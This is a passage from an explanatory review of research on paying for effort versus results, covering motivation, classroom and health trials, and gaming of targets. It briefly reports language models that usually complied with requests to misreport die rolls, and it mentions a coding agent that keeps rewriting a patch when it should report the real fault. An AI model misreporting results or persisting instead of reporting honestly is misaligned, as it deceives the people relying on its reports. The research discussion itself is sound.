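| Reward for turning up | A fee for coming to the laboratory | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Reward for taking part | A fee for working on the puzzles, however badly | −0.40 |
| Reward for finishing | A dollar for each completed puzzle | −0.36 |
| Reward for doing well | A bonus for beating most other people | −0.28 |
| Positive feedback | "You did better than most" | +0.33 |

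The average person who received a reward for taking part later spent less time on the task than about 66 per cent of people who had received none, even though nobody could fail to earn the reward. Deci and colleagues argue that people can experience a reward as an attempt to control them or as a sign that they are good at something. In their view, a fee for merely taking part feels controlling and is no sign of skill. A bonus for doing well also feels controlling, but it is a sign of skill too, which partly offsets the harm.

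However, this favorable result depends on earning the bonus. The largest drop, 0.88 standard deviations, occurred among people whose performance earned them less than the full reward.

A related explanation is that people work out their own motives from the circumstances. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that the certificate was the only reason to draw. A surprise certificate can't have that effect because the child has already finished drawing. This explanation fits the nursery school results.

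In *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, Eisenberger and the psychologist Judy Cameron (1996) thought that researchers had exaggerated the harm rewards do. They argued that it occurs only under narrow and avoidable conditions, mainly when people expect a tangible reward and get it regardless of how well they do. They worried that the public would turn against programmes that give children money or pizza for reading books.

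Robert Eisenberger, David Pierce and Judy Cameron responded to the 1999 meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues with their own calculations. Rewards for meeting a vague standard reduced the time people later spent on the task without pay. Rewards for meeting a definite standard left that time unchanged but increased the interest people reported, and rewards for outperforming others increased both. According to Eisenberger, rewards can strengthen people's sense of control, which is the opposite of what Deci and colleagues would expect. A later experiment on learned industriousness found that people who earned $1 for each correct answer as the standard steadily rose spent more free time on the task than people who were unpaid or faced a constant standard.

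The two sides disagree about the effect of paying people for doing well, but both find that paying them merely for taking part reduces their interest in an enjoyable task. Rewarding effort by counting hours or attendance could therefore reduce interest too. The risk is smaller for dull work, because people have little interest in it to lose, and Deci and colleagues found no harm from rewards on dull tasks.

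This is compatible with learned industriousness. Eisenberger's participants had to do something demanding, not just attend, to earn a reward. Clay and colleagues also chose a new task for their unpaid test because they expected payment might have reduced people's interest in the old one. Someone could finish Clay's experiment less interested in playing the memory game but more willing to attempt hard sums.

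### Attention to process in dieting and exercise

A 2012 study by Alexandra Freund and Marie Hennecke followed 126 overweight women through six weeks of a low-calorie diet. The women received no payment or praise for their methods. Those who concentrated on how they were eating lost more weight than those who concentrated on the weight they wanted to lose. But the researchers didn't assign the women to either focus, and slow progress may have made some of them think more about their weight.

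In an exercise experiment from the same year, Ayelet Fishbach and Jinhee Choi did vary what people thought about. They asked some gym users to describe what they hoped to gain from working out and others to describe the workout itself. Those who thought about their goals planned to run longer on the treadmill than the other group but ran for less time. Thinking about results may therefore help people decide to begin, while attention to the activity helps them continue. This would be one reason athletes often do well with both kinds of goal.

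### Knowing when to stop

Eisenberger treated students' spending longer on unsolvable puzzles, and rats' continuing to press a lever that no longer produced food, as signs of industriousness. Both were useful measures of persistence, but the students and rats would have lost nothing by stopping sooner.

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in escalating commitment. In an experiment published in 1976, Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to fund, learned that it had done badly, and then gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who had not made the original choice, or whose division had done well, gave the previously funded division less than $10 million on average.

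Suppose a firm has spent £60,000 on a program that would be worth £200,000 if it worked. The chance of success has fallen to 10 per cent, and finishing the job would cost another £40,000. The firm should stop, because it would be spending £40,000 for an expected return of £20,000. A manager who earns a bonus for every hour on the project has no reason to stop. A manager who is judged only on whether the project succeeds also has a reason to continue, since stopping guarantees failure. But a manager who has to justify the decision can show the calculation and stop. A coding agent that keeps rewriting a patch, when it should report that the fault lies in someone else's software, makes the same mistake as the first two managers.

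In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared ways to keep people from putting more money into a failing choice. Participants divided a marketing budget between two beers, then learned that the one they had backed was selling poorly. Those who expected the researchers to judge how they made the decision put less additional money into that beer than those who expected to be judged on how it turned out. The participants were spending imaginary money on a problem that was new to them, so the effect may be weaker among managers who have spent years on a project.

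Judging how people decide and rewarding their effort are both ways of supervising process, but the first can therefore make people less persistent, while the second tends to make them more persistent. A target for results can also help people stop. In the same experiment, participants held back more money when they had a minimum sales target and knew that missing it would mean a change of plan.

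## Field experiments that paid for inputs or for outputs

Laboratory participants usually spend about an hour making decisions about imaginary money. Researchers have also run longer experiments in schools, clinics and health programmes. Some participants earned money or prizes for what they did (an input incentive), and others for what they achieved (an output incentive). Schoolchildren learned more when they earned rewards for practice than for test scores. Adults got similar results under both kinds of incentive, though the costs and side effects differed.

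### Paying children to practise

*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) compared paying for inputs with paying for outputs in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune. Pupils in grades 4 to 6 practised mathematics on tablets, in modules on topics such as two-digit multiplication. After a wrong answer, they could look at the full solution. They mastered a module once they got eight of their last ten questions right. Each unit of lessons took about six weeks and ended with two tests a few days apart.

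All the pupils had the same modules and tests. One group earned points as they worked towards mastering the modules, another earned points for correct answers on the first test, and a control group earned nothing. Pupils in either paid group could earn about 2,000 points per unit, worth 200 rupees (a little over $3), to spend in an online shop. Nobody earned points for the second test, which Hirshleifer used to measure learning. Paying for that test would have given one group an extra reason to try hard or cheat on it.

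The table gives each paid group's lead over the control group, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Paid for practice | Paid for test results |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the modules | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| First test | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Second test (nobody paid) | 0.58 | 0.24 |

On the second test, the average pupil who had earned points for practice did better than about 72 per cent of the control group. The average pupil who had earned points for test results did better than about 59 per cent, a lead that was not statistically significant in most of the analyses. Raising one pupil's score by a tenth of a standard deviation cost about $0.32 by rewarding practice and $0.60 by rewarding test results.

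Pupils who could earn points on the first test did no more work on the modules than the control group. They scored higher on that test, but their lead had shrunk when they were tested again a few days later with nothing to gain. The drop may be chance, or they may have tried harder on the test that earned points.

Paying pupils for practice seems to have worked by making them concentrate more. They needed noticeably fewer questions to master each module, but they did not clearly spend more time answering questions. Pupils often played games or used the camera on their tablets instead of working, so there was room for their attention to improve.

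The "input" in this experiment included correctness as well as effort, since pupils earned points by getting answers right, with help available. Paying for time would have been easy to cheat, because a pupil could log in and do something else. Hirshleifer accepts that mastery could be called an intermediate output. The scheme was therefore closer to a verifier applied early and often than to a reviewer who judges method.

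The results also don't cover the weakest pupils well. About a quarter of pupils missed the second test, largely because teachers had not given grade-level work to children who were behind.

### Not knowing how to raise a score

It may seem odd that children who wanted points on a test did not practise for it. In Hirshleifer's model, a pupil keeps adding effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns:

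h′ × (p_m + p_y × f′) = c′

Here h′ is the mastery gained from a little more effort, f′ is how much a unit of mastery adds to the test score, and c′ is how unpleasant the extra effort is. Pupils receive p_m for each unit of mastery and p_y for each unit of test score, and one of these payments is zero in each paid group.

Hirshleifer offered both groups the same maximum reward, which makes the two incentives equally strong if f′ is 1 and pupils know it. If a pupil believes that a unit of mastery adds only half a unit to her test score, the test payment gives her half as much reason to practise as the module payment would, whether she is mistaken or f′ really is 0.5. Hirshleifer could not measure f′, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the payment rates rather than from pupils' mistakes.

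*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2010) reports a series of randomised trials in over 250 urban schools in the United States, in which payments for inputs raised achievement but payments for outputs did not. Paying pupils for quizzes on books they had read, an input, raised scores by about 0.14 standard deviations. Fryer suggested that pupils don't know how to turn effort into scores. Conversations with pupils suggested that the rewards excited them but that they had little idea how to respond.

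Fryer tested payments for inputs and payments for outputs in separate trials, so differences between the cities or the pupils could explain some of the contrast in results. Fryer also lists other possible explanations. Pupils may lack self-control, the test may be too unpredictable to be worth working for, or effort may raise scores only when combined with something pupils can't supply, such as good teaching.

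Hirshleifer's experiment partly tested the ignorance explanation. Half of the classrooms in the two paid groups swapped schemes for the second unit. If earning points for practice had taught pupils that practice raises scores, those who switched to test pay should have done better than those who had been on it all along. There was no clear sign of this, but each sequence of schemes had only seven classrooms, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

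People can also benefit from a method without noticing that it works. Hirshleifer cites research in which college students tried more effective ways of studying but did not recognise them as better, and in which experienced farmers and factory managers overlooked things that greatly affected their output. The children in Mumbai and Pune mostly changed how hard they concentrated, which is difficult to observe in oneself. Their classmates were improving at the same time, so a pupil who compared herself with them would have seen no change.

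If the problem is that pupils don't know how practice leads to results, paying them for practice has to continue for as long as anyone wants them to practice. A pupil who had learned the connection could move on to rewards for results, much as a dart thrower moves from technique to score.

Damon Clark and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Using goals to motivate college students*, even though college students should know more about studying than ten-year-olds do. They asked students to set their own goals, with no money attached. Goals for completing a task, such as a number of practice exams, had modest benefits, while goals for performance in the course had no detectable effect. The two kinds of goal were tested in separate experiments, so the contrast is again between studies. Students who know that practice exams help may still put them off, so the pattern may reflect self-control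 as well as knowledge.

### Rewards that arrive too late

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model it by multiplying the value of anything in the future by a number β below 1. Suppose practising this afternoon would cause a boy 8 units of discomfort and earn him a reward worth 10. If he gets the reward at once, he practises. If the reward comes after the test and his β is 0.7, it feels worth only 7 and he doesn't. When he thinks about practising next week, the discomfort is in the future too and shrinks to 5.6, which is less than 7, so he sincerely plans to do it then.

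Before the experiment, Hirshleifer's team had pupils choose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. The team counted about 16 per cent of them as present-biased, meaning they were less patient about waiting from today until next week than from next week until the week after. Practice pay raised these pupils' scores by 0.28 standard deviations more than it raised other pupils' scores, which put them about 0.83 above the control group. Test pay had no extra effect on them.

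But present bias, measured this way, accounts for little of the overall result. An extra 0.28 for 16 per cent of pupils adds less than 0.05 to the group's average, while the gap between the two kinds of pay was 0.34. Pupils who weren't present-biased also responded strongly to pay for practice. The measure was rough, however. It covered only two weeks, and 17 per cent of the pupils made at least one choice that no consistent preference could explain.

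The prizes took two to three weeks to arrive in both groups. Under practice pay, however, a running total of points appeared on the screen sooner, and participants could spend the points during the unit. An experiment on exercise by Shilpa Aggarwal and colleagues found that increasing the frequency of payments made no difference.

Hirshleifer's practice pay combined several advantages: pupils earned points for a different activity, earned them more often, and could always see their total. No group was paid for a short test every week, which would have kept the quick rewards without paying for practice. The trial therefore shows that the package worked better than a single payment for a test weeks later, but not that rewards for inputs would beat equally prompt rewards for outputs.

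### When the paid input crowds out the rest

Hirshleifer drew the questions for both tests from the same pools as the modules, with the numbers changed. This is a sensible way to check whether children learned what they practised, but it can't show whether they neglected reading or paid less attention to the teacher.

*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2012, revised 2017) used broader measures. It covers the Houston trial, where payments for mastering mathematics objectives raised mathematics scores slightly and lowered reading scores by about as much. Science and social studies scores also fell. Pupils in the paid schools mastered 1.09 standard deviations more objectives than pupils in the other schools, so the gain in mathematics scores was small for the amount of extra work.

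Paying children to practise seems to have worked far better in India than in Houston, but the two trials differed in the children's ages, the length of the scheme and much else. The Houston trial also paid teachers bonuses for test results. The most obvious difference is how closely each trial's test matched the work children were paid for. Paying children to practise certain questions can greatly improve their performance on similar questions but only slightly improve it in the subject as a whole.

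Pupils in Washington DC earned money for attendance, behaviour, homework, interim tests and wearing the school uniform, and their scores rose in both mathematics and reading. Attendance and homework help in every subject, so these payments gave pupils no reason to favour one subject over another. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the Houston pupils treated school subjects as competing for their effort. Washington was one of the cities in Fryer's earlier trials, so its result isn't additional support for paying for inputs.

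In Houston, pupils who had started with low scores were still behind after the payments stopped, in mathematics as well as reading. Fryer and colleagues think these pupils had learned something discouraging about themselves. In their model, a pupil doesn't know how much her effort achieves, and revises her estimate after each result:

new estimate = [σ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)] × old estimate + [μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)] × result

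Here μ² measures how unsure she was at first, and σ² measures how much luck affects the result. Suppose she expects a unit of effort to add 10 points to her score, and it adds 2. If σ² is 3 and μ² is 1, her estimate falls to 8, because she puts most of the disappointment down to luck. If a payment leads her to work twice as hard and each unit still adds only 2, luck is a less likely explanation. The variance per unit of effort drops from 3 to 0.75, and her estimate falls to about 5.4. She may then sensibly decide to work less than if nobody had paid her.

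As a check, Fryer and colleagues looked at paid pupils whose test scores were lower than their work on the objectives predicted. A year later, these pupils scored 0.25 standard deviations below those whose scores had matched the prediction, while pupils who had beaten the prediction scored 0.50 above them. This fits the model, but it would also happen if some children were consistently better at tests than others. Surveys showed little change in how much the pupils enjoyed schoolwork, which counts against the rival explanation that payment had reduced their interest.

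### Adults who can choose their own methods

Trained professionals are more likely than children to know how to achieve the results they are offered money for. Donato, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Different strokes for different folks?*, studied maternity care providers in India. Some could earn money for giving recommended treatment and others for good health outcomes, including fewer cases of postpartum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth). Haemorrhage fell by similar amounts under the two contracts, but the payments for outcomes came to four times as much as the payments for treatment.

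Providers did equally well whatever their qualifications when paid for inputs, but those with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" when paid for outcomes. An earlier version of the paper put this more firmly and said that the better-qualified providers had used new strategies. This would be expected if paying for outputs works best with agents who know things their employer doesn't, but the softer wording in the published paper suggests that the evidence is not strong.

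Paying for inputs had an advantage in this trial because the researchers could check which treatments the providers gave. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016) argued in a conference abstract about the trial, *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care*, that paying for inputs is best when the payer can check the treatments given and knows how well each one works. They thought paying for good health might be better where treatment is hard to verify and the payer knows little about local conditions.

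People trying to lose weight know that eating less will help, even though they are not experts, and they can check the result on a scale. *Effectiveness of Goal-Directed and Outcome-Based Financial Incentives for Weight Loss* (Ladapo, Orstad and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial that enrolled 668 adults with obesity from low-income neighbourhoods in New York and Los Angeles. Everyone received a year's membership of the weight-loss programme WW, a scale, a food diary, a fitness tracker and monthly check-ins.

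One group received only these resources. A second could also earn up to $750 over six months for specific behaviours, including $60 a month for attending at least half the WW sessions and up to $30 a month for recording food and weight. A third could earn up to $750 for losing weight.

| | Resources only | Paid for behaviour | Paid for weight loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost at least 5% of their weight by 6 months | 22.1% | 39.0% | 49.1% |
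| Average loss at 6 months | 2.2 kg | 4.5 kg | 4.8 kg |
| At least 5% below starting weight at 12 months | 31.3% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| Average loss at 12 months | 2.7 kg | 5.4 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Kept a food diary at 6 months | 61% | 85% | 67% |
| Met the exercise target at 6 months | 33% | 47% | 32% |
| Average payment | none | $440 | $304 |

The ten-point lead for weight-loss pay at six months exaggerates its advantage, because the payments encouraged people to lose 5 per cent of their weight and many only just did so. The two paid groups lost nearly the same amount of weight in kilograms. By 12 months, six months after the payments had ended, about the same share of each group had met the 5 per cent target. The behaviour group had lost slightly more weight on average by then, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

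The researchers had expected payments for behaviour to work better. Those payments did change behaviour, and at 12 months the people who had been offered them were still more likely to keep a food diary and record their weight than the people offered money for losing weight. But the weight-loss payment group lost as much weight as the behaviour group, even though they did hardly more of the recommended activities than people who were paid nothing. They must have done something the researchers weren't tracking, most likely eating less. The trial found no sign that they used dangerous methods more often than the other groups.

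At six months, the incentives had cost about $195 per extra kilogram lost in the behaviour group and about $118 in the weight-loss group, both relative to the resources-only group. At 12 months, the figures were $164 and $162. Paying for weight loss was therefore cheaper for quick results, but perhaps not for lasting ones.

The 12-month results are much less certain than the six-month results, because the researchers had weights for only 55 per cent of participants at 12 months, compared with 75 per cent at six. When Ladapo and colleagues accounted for the missing weights in other ways, the 12-month differences between the groups largely disappeared. Neither kind of payment reduced people's reported motivation to lose weight, so the trial does not support the fear that money would replace that motivation.

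### A manager's rating or a test score

Teachers have to produce several results, some of which are hard to measure. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, ran an experiment in more than 230 private schools in Pakistan. In some schools, every teacher received a 5 per cent raise. In the others, teachers received between 0 and 10 per cent depending on their rank among colleagues. Some of these schools ranked teachers by their pupils' progress on tests, and the rest by a manager's rating. The size and timing of the raises were the same under both ranking systems, so delay can't explain any difference in results.

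Test scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations under both systems. They rose just as much on questions from international tests, which teachers could not have drilled in advance, so pupils seem to have learned something more general than the answers to the school's exams.

Pupils whose teachers earned raises from test scores reported less love of learning, and were more likely to want to change schools, than pupils whose teachers were rated by managers. On an overall index of social and emotional development, the gap was only 0.05 standard deviations. Neither group differed significantly on this index from pupils in schools with flat raises, so the evidence of harm from test-score pay is stronger when it is compared with managers' ratings than with no incentive.

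The researchers also filmed 6,800 hours of lessons. Teachers on test-score pay were harsher with their classes and involved pupils less. They spent about five times as long on test preparation as teachers in schools with flat raises, but this was still less than 4 per cent of lesson time (0.76 minutes of every 20, compared with 0.14). The change in how teachers treated their classes may matter more to children than the extra test preparation.

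A manager's rating is only partly process supervision. Managers, usually principals or vice-principals, could reward whatever they liked, as long as they gave each teacher four to ten criteria in advance. Some criteria concerned method, such as handling bad behaviour better. Others concerned results, such as improving pupils' spoken English, and some had little to do with teaching, such as helping to organise an after-school event. On average, managers gave high ratings to teachers who taught well and to those whose pupils made progress on tests. Each rating was a single score for the whole year, given by someone who could see both the lessons and their outcome.

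The effect of the ratings depended on the manager, and under the worst fifth of managers there was no detectable effect. In schools where teachers thought effort was less reliably linked to pay, they worked fewer hours and their pupils learned less. Managers could also bring back the distortion that ratings are meant to avoid. When a manager had set test-score goals before knowing how the school would award raises, and the rating then determined pay, test scores rose but pupils' social and emotional development suffered.

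These schools may also have been unusually suited to ratings. They served well-off families, and managers watched each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year, about twice as often as principals do in the United States. Andrabi and Brown found no evidence that managers showed favouritism or bias against women. Ratings might work less well in schools where managers are busier or less fair.

Another trial in Pakistan compared managers' judgement with a count of activities rather than a measure of results. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay*, Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri studied government staff who advise farmers, across 131 tehsils (subdivisions of districts) in Punjab. Some staff earned bonuses for activity that a digital system recorded. For others, supervisors decided who got a bonus, with or without light oversight of their decisions. All three schemes increased outreach, though in different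 ways. Supervisors with discretion can therefore also match a direct measure of inputs, at least in how much work gets done.

### Skill, knowledge and delay

The trials broadly fit the prediction that paying for outputs compares more favorably with paying for inputs when the agent knows more than the supervisor. But the evidence comes mostly from comparisons between separate studies. The table marks the cases where even paying for inputs and paying for outputs were tested in different studies.

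| People | Their skill | The payer's knowledge of good methods | How soon they could see results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, India | Low | Good, for the topics tested | After about six weeks | Input pay better |
| Pupils, US cities | Low | Fair | At the next test | Input pay better (separate trials) |
| College students, no pay | Moderate | Good | At the next exam | Task goals better (separate trials) |
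| Maternity care providers, India | Mixed, some high | Good, from medical guidelines | Soon after each birth | About equal; output pay cost more |
| Adults losing weight, US | Moderate | Good, from medical guidelines | On any day, with a scale | About equal |
| Teachers, Pakistan | Moderate to high | Varied by manager | At the end of each term | Equal test scores; ratings had fewer side effects |

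Within single trials, there is little evidence on whether skill affects how well people do under each kind of payment. The maternity study weakly suggests that better-qualified people do better under output pay. Hirshleifer found no sign that the benefits varied with pupils' earlier scores. In Houston, contrary to what one might expect, the weakest pupils benefited least from being paid for an input, and ended up worse off. One reason may be that choosing an input for someone doesn't guarantee that they can learn from it. A child who has fallen behind may need easier material or a teacher's help before practice is useful.

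The input schemes also had well-informed designers, who mostly paid for activities that medical guidelines or research on learning had already identified as useful. None of them deliberately paid for an ineffective method, which an employer with mistaken ideas might reward unknowingly. The trials therefore come close to the best case for rewarding inputs. Even so, people paid for losing weight did about as well as those paid for following the guidelines.

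The effects of delay and skill are hard to separate in these comparisons. The children in India had to wait weeks for a test they may not have known how to prepare for, while the adults in the New York weight-loss trial had a familiar task and could check their progress every morning. Output pay might have worked better in India with a short weekly quiz, and worse in New York if participants had been unable to weigh themselves at home.

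## Gaming by people in laboratories and workplaces

Teachers in Pakistan spent more of each lesson on test preparation when their raises depended on test scores, but the scores that followed were real. People elsewhere have reported results they never achieved, or followed a required procedure in a way that helped no one. Experiments show fairly clearly when people lie about results. Evidence on people following procedures without benefit comes mostly from hospitals and other workplaces, where causes are harder to identify.

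### Lying about a word count

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates one minute per round to make words from a set of seven letters. After two practice rounds, the researchers told some students to do their best in the next seven rounds. They gave others a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had managed in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they reached it.

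The students then checked their own work with a Scrabble dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine or more valid words. Those in the paid group took their earnings from an envelope of $14 and returned the rest. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their anonymous workbooks and answer sheets into separate boxes. The students did not know that the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet using an extra round, in which every student had a different set of letters.

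| | Do your best | Goal of nine words | Goal of nine words, with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overclaimed at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims when the true count was eight | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

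Someone who read only the answer sheets would have overestimated the paid group's success rate by more than a third. The goals had a clearer effect on honesty than on output. The average number of valid words did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups, perhaps because a one-minute limit leaves little room for persistence.

Some false claims were probably honest mistakes. But careless students should understate their results as often as they overstate them, and only the do-your-best group came close to doing so. The evidence against unpaid goals is weaker than the evidence against goals in general, because it depends on one-sided tests. The difference between the unpaid goal group and the do-your-best group would not have been significant on the more usual two-sided test. The paid and unpaid goal groups did not differ significantly either, so we can't tell from this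 experiment how much the money added.

Students lied mostly about near misses. Those who lied in some rounds and admitted failure in others had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted failure. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself, and that a narrow miss is more painful to admit. Most students never lied, and only one took more money than the answer sheet entitled them to, by one dollar.

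### Targets with a threshold

The near misses raise the question of whether people cheat because they are judged on results or because the reward comes as a lump sum. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon gave the same word task to 158 Canadian students under three pay schemes. One group earned 40 cents per word, another earned $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, and the third earned $3.60 for each round in which they finished in roughly the top 15 per cent of their session.

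All three groups produced about the same number of valid words, but students with the target overclaimed more than two and a half times as many words as students in either of the other groups. This may be because a student with eight words could gain $3.60 from one false word under the target, compared with 40 cents under the piece rate. A student with three words needed six false words to gain the same $3.60. The odds of cheating fell by about 77 per cent for each additional word a student was short of the target.

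Since all three groups were paid for results, much of the cheating in the earlier experiment may have come from the threshold. If so, a manager could reduce it by paying a little for each unit of output, without supervising how people work. But Cadsby and colleagues ran only one session for each scheme, so other differences between the sessions could explain part of the result.

Other studies of goals and cheating have had mixed results. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* reports that a series of high goals increased unethical behaviour, apparently by wearing down people's self-control. Keith (2018), in *Undesirable Effects of Goal Setting on Perceived Fairness, Commitment, and Unethical Behavior*, repeated and extended an American experiment. The 101 participants did a search task with do-your-best goals, constantly high goals or rising goals. Keith did not find the expected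 effect on unethical behaviour, although people thought rising goals less fair and felt less committed to them. With about 34 people for each kind of goal, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

A goal to learn something may give people less reason to cheat. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (2019), Welsh, Bush and colleagues report laboratory and field studies in which learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while harder outcome goals made it worse. They think outcome goals make people preoccupied with avoiding failure. Research on students is partly consistent with these findings. *Goals, norms, attitudes and self-efficacy as predictors of academic dishonesty* cites meta-analyses in which students who wanted to master the material cheated less, while findings for students who wanted to perform well were mixed. But nobody assigned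 these students their goals, and those who care about a subject may differ from their classmates in other ways.

### The dispute over "Goals Gone Wild"

Researchers argued angrily over whether such findings should change how managers use goals. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers should treat a demanding goal like a prescription drug, which needs careful dosing and a warning label. The paper described two ways people cheat. They may use dishonest methods to reach a goal, as Sears mechanics did in the early 1990s when they sold unnecessary repairs under a quota of $147 an hour. Or they may report success that never happened. Employees of the eye-care company Bausch & Lomb recorded sales that had not taken place, and staff at the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to meet a shipping target.

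Goals can also do harm when everyone is honest. In a 1990 experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, students corrected a college brochure paragraph that contained grammatical errors and obvious errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than students told to work on only one kind. As in the multitask model, people neglected work outside their goal, but here they did so without a financial incentive.

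Locke and Latham replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009) that the critics relied largely on anecdotes and had few causal studies. They responded to the word experiment by asking, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" In a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that the finding was not typical, and said this was because goal-setting researchers had rarely used tasks in which people could cheat.

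If an experimenter counts the finished units, participants have no chance to lie about them, so hundreds of successful experiments of that kind provide almost no evidence about how often goals lead to lying. That lack of evidence doesn't mean the lying is common.

Locke and Latham were also right to distrust the company stories. Sears paid its service advisers commission and, as Lynn Sharp Paine described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1994, set quotas for particular jobs such as wheel alignments, so the scandal involved a financial incentive and required activities as well as a sales goal. *Goals Gone Wild* also blames the Pinto's unsafe fuel tank on Ford's target of a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000", and mentions a calculation that paying for lawsuits would cost less than a repair. But the legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that Ford had prepared the calculation, which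 covered American cars in general, for the safety regulator and had not used it to design the Pinto.

### Asking a machine for a result

In many scandals, the person who sets the target doesn't do the cheating and may prefer not to know about it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how people behave in that position in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one to six cents a roll, depending on the number reported. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in different ways.

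| How participants had the rolls reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the second study, 801 participants chose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as honest under each kind of instruction as participants in the first study.

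These percentages somewhat overstate how much people cheated with the dial, because any setting other than full accuracy counted as cheating. Someone who moved it by one notch was counted as a cheater even though they had not asked for ten sixes. But the pattern remained when the researchers changed the labels on the dial, and when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

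Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people have to admit to themselves. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only asked for a result, even if the machine produces false reports to achieve it. Having to specify a method can therefore restrain the supervisor, which is a separate benefit from monitoring the worker.

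Vague instructions don't always lead to so much cheating. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and by their own account only about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, a share similar to that among people who wrote rules. They were about equally likely to ask human agents and machines to cheat. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, even though they earned money for following instructions, while GPT-4 and three other language models of the time usually complied. A manager who sets a bad target for people can therefore hope that some of them will object. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

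### Test scores and classroom visits

People at work have gamed both results and procedures, sometimes in the same line of work. In 1996, Chicago's public schools began using test scores to decide which pupils had to repeat a grade and which schools went on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where pupils' tests shared unlikely blocks of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when the stakes rose. In 2002 the school system retested some of the suspect classes under closer supervision. Their scores fell by more than a grade level on average, while classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept most of their gains.

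Judging teachers by how they teach gives them no reason to alter answer sheets, but the judgement can become a formality. *The Widget Effect*, a 2009 study of 12 American school districts by The New Teacher Project, found that administrators usually based their ratings on one or two short classroom visits. In the districts where the only ratings were "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory", more than 99 per cent of teachers were rated satisfactory. The administrators followed the procedure but rated almost everyone the same, so teachers had no need to game it. The managers in Pakistan, who visited each teacher far more often, gave more informative ratings.

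### Heart surgery and pneumonia

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. Surgeons can lower such a rate by operating better, or by avoiding patients who are sicker than the adjustment accounts for.

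*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, tested whether publishing death rates for bypass surgery improved care or led surgeons to avoid sicker patients. It compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published the rates, with those in the rest of the country, and included patients who did not have surgery. In the two states, bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes and higher costs. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63 per cent of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. The extent of the harm is uncertain, because Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found no loss of access to surgery among elderly patients in New York.

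Hospitals also had to meet standards for what their staff did. One measure was the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Some evidence supported the four-hour limit. In a study of nearly 14,000 patients by Peter Houck and colleagues (2004), 6.8 per cent of those treated within four hours died in hospital, compared with 7.4 per cent of those treated later. But doctors often can't be sure within four hours that a patient has pneumonia, so the surest way to meet the standard was to give antibiotics to anyone who might have it.

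Kanwar and colleagues (2007) compared 518 patients admitted to a hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis before and after the four-hour antibiotic rule. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 54 to 66 per cent, but the share who turned out to have pneumonia fell from 76 to 59 per cent. At another hospital, Welker and colleagues (2008) found that tightening the standard from eight hours to four made diagnoses less accurate without getting antibiotics to patients sooner.

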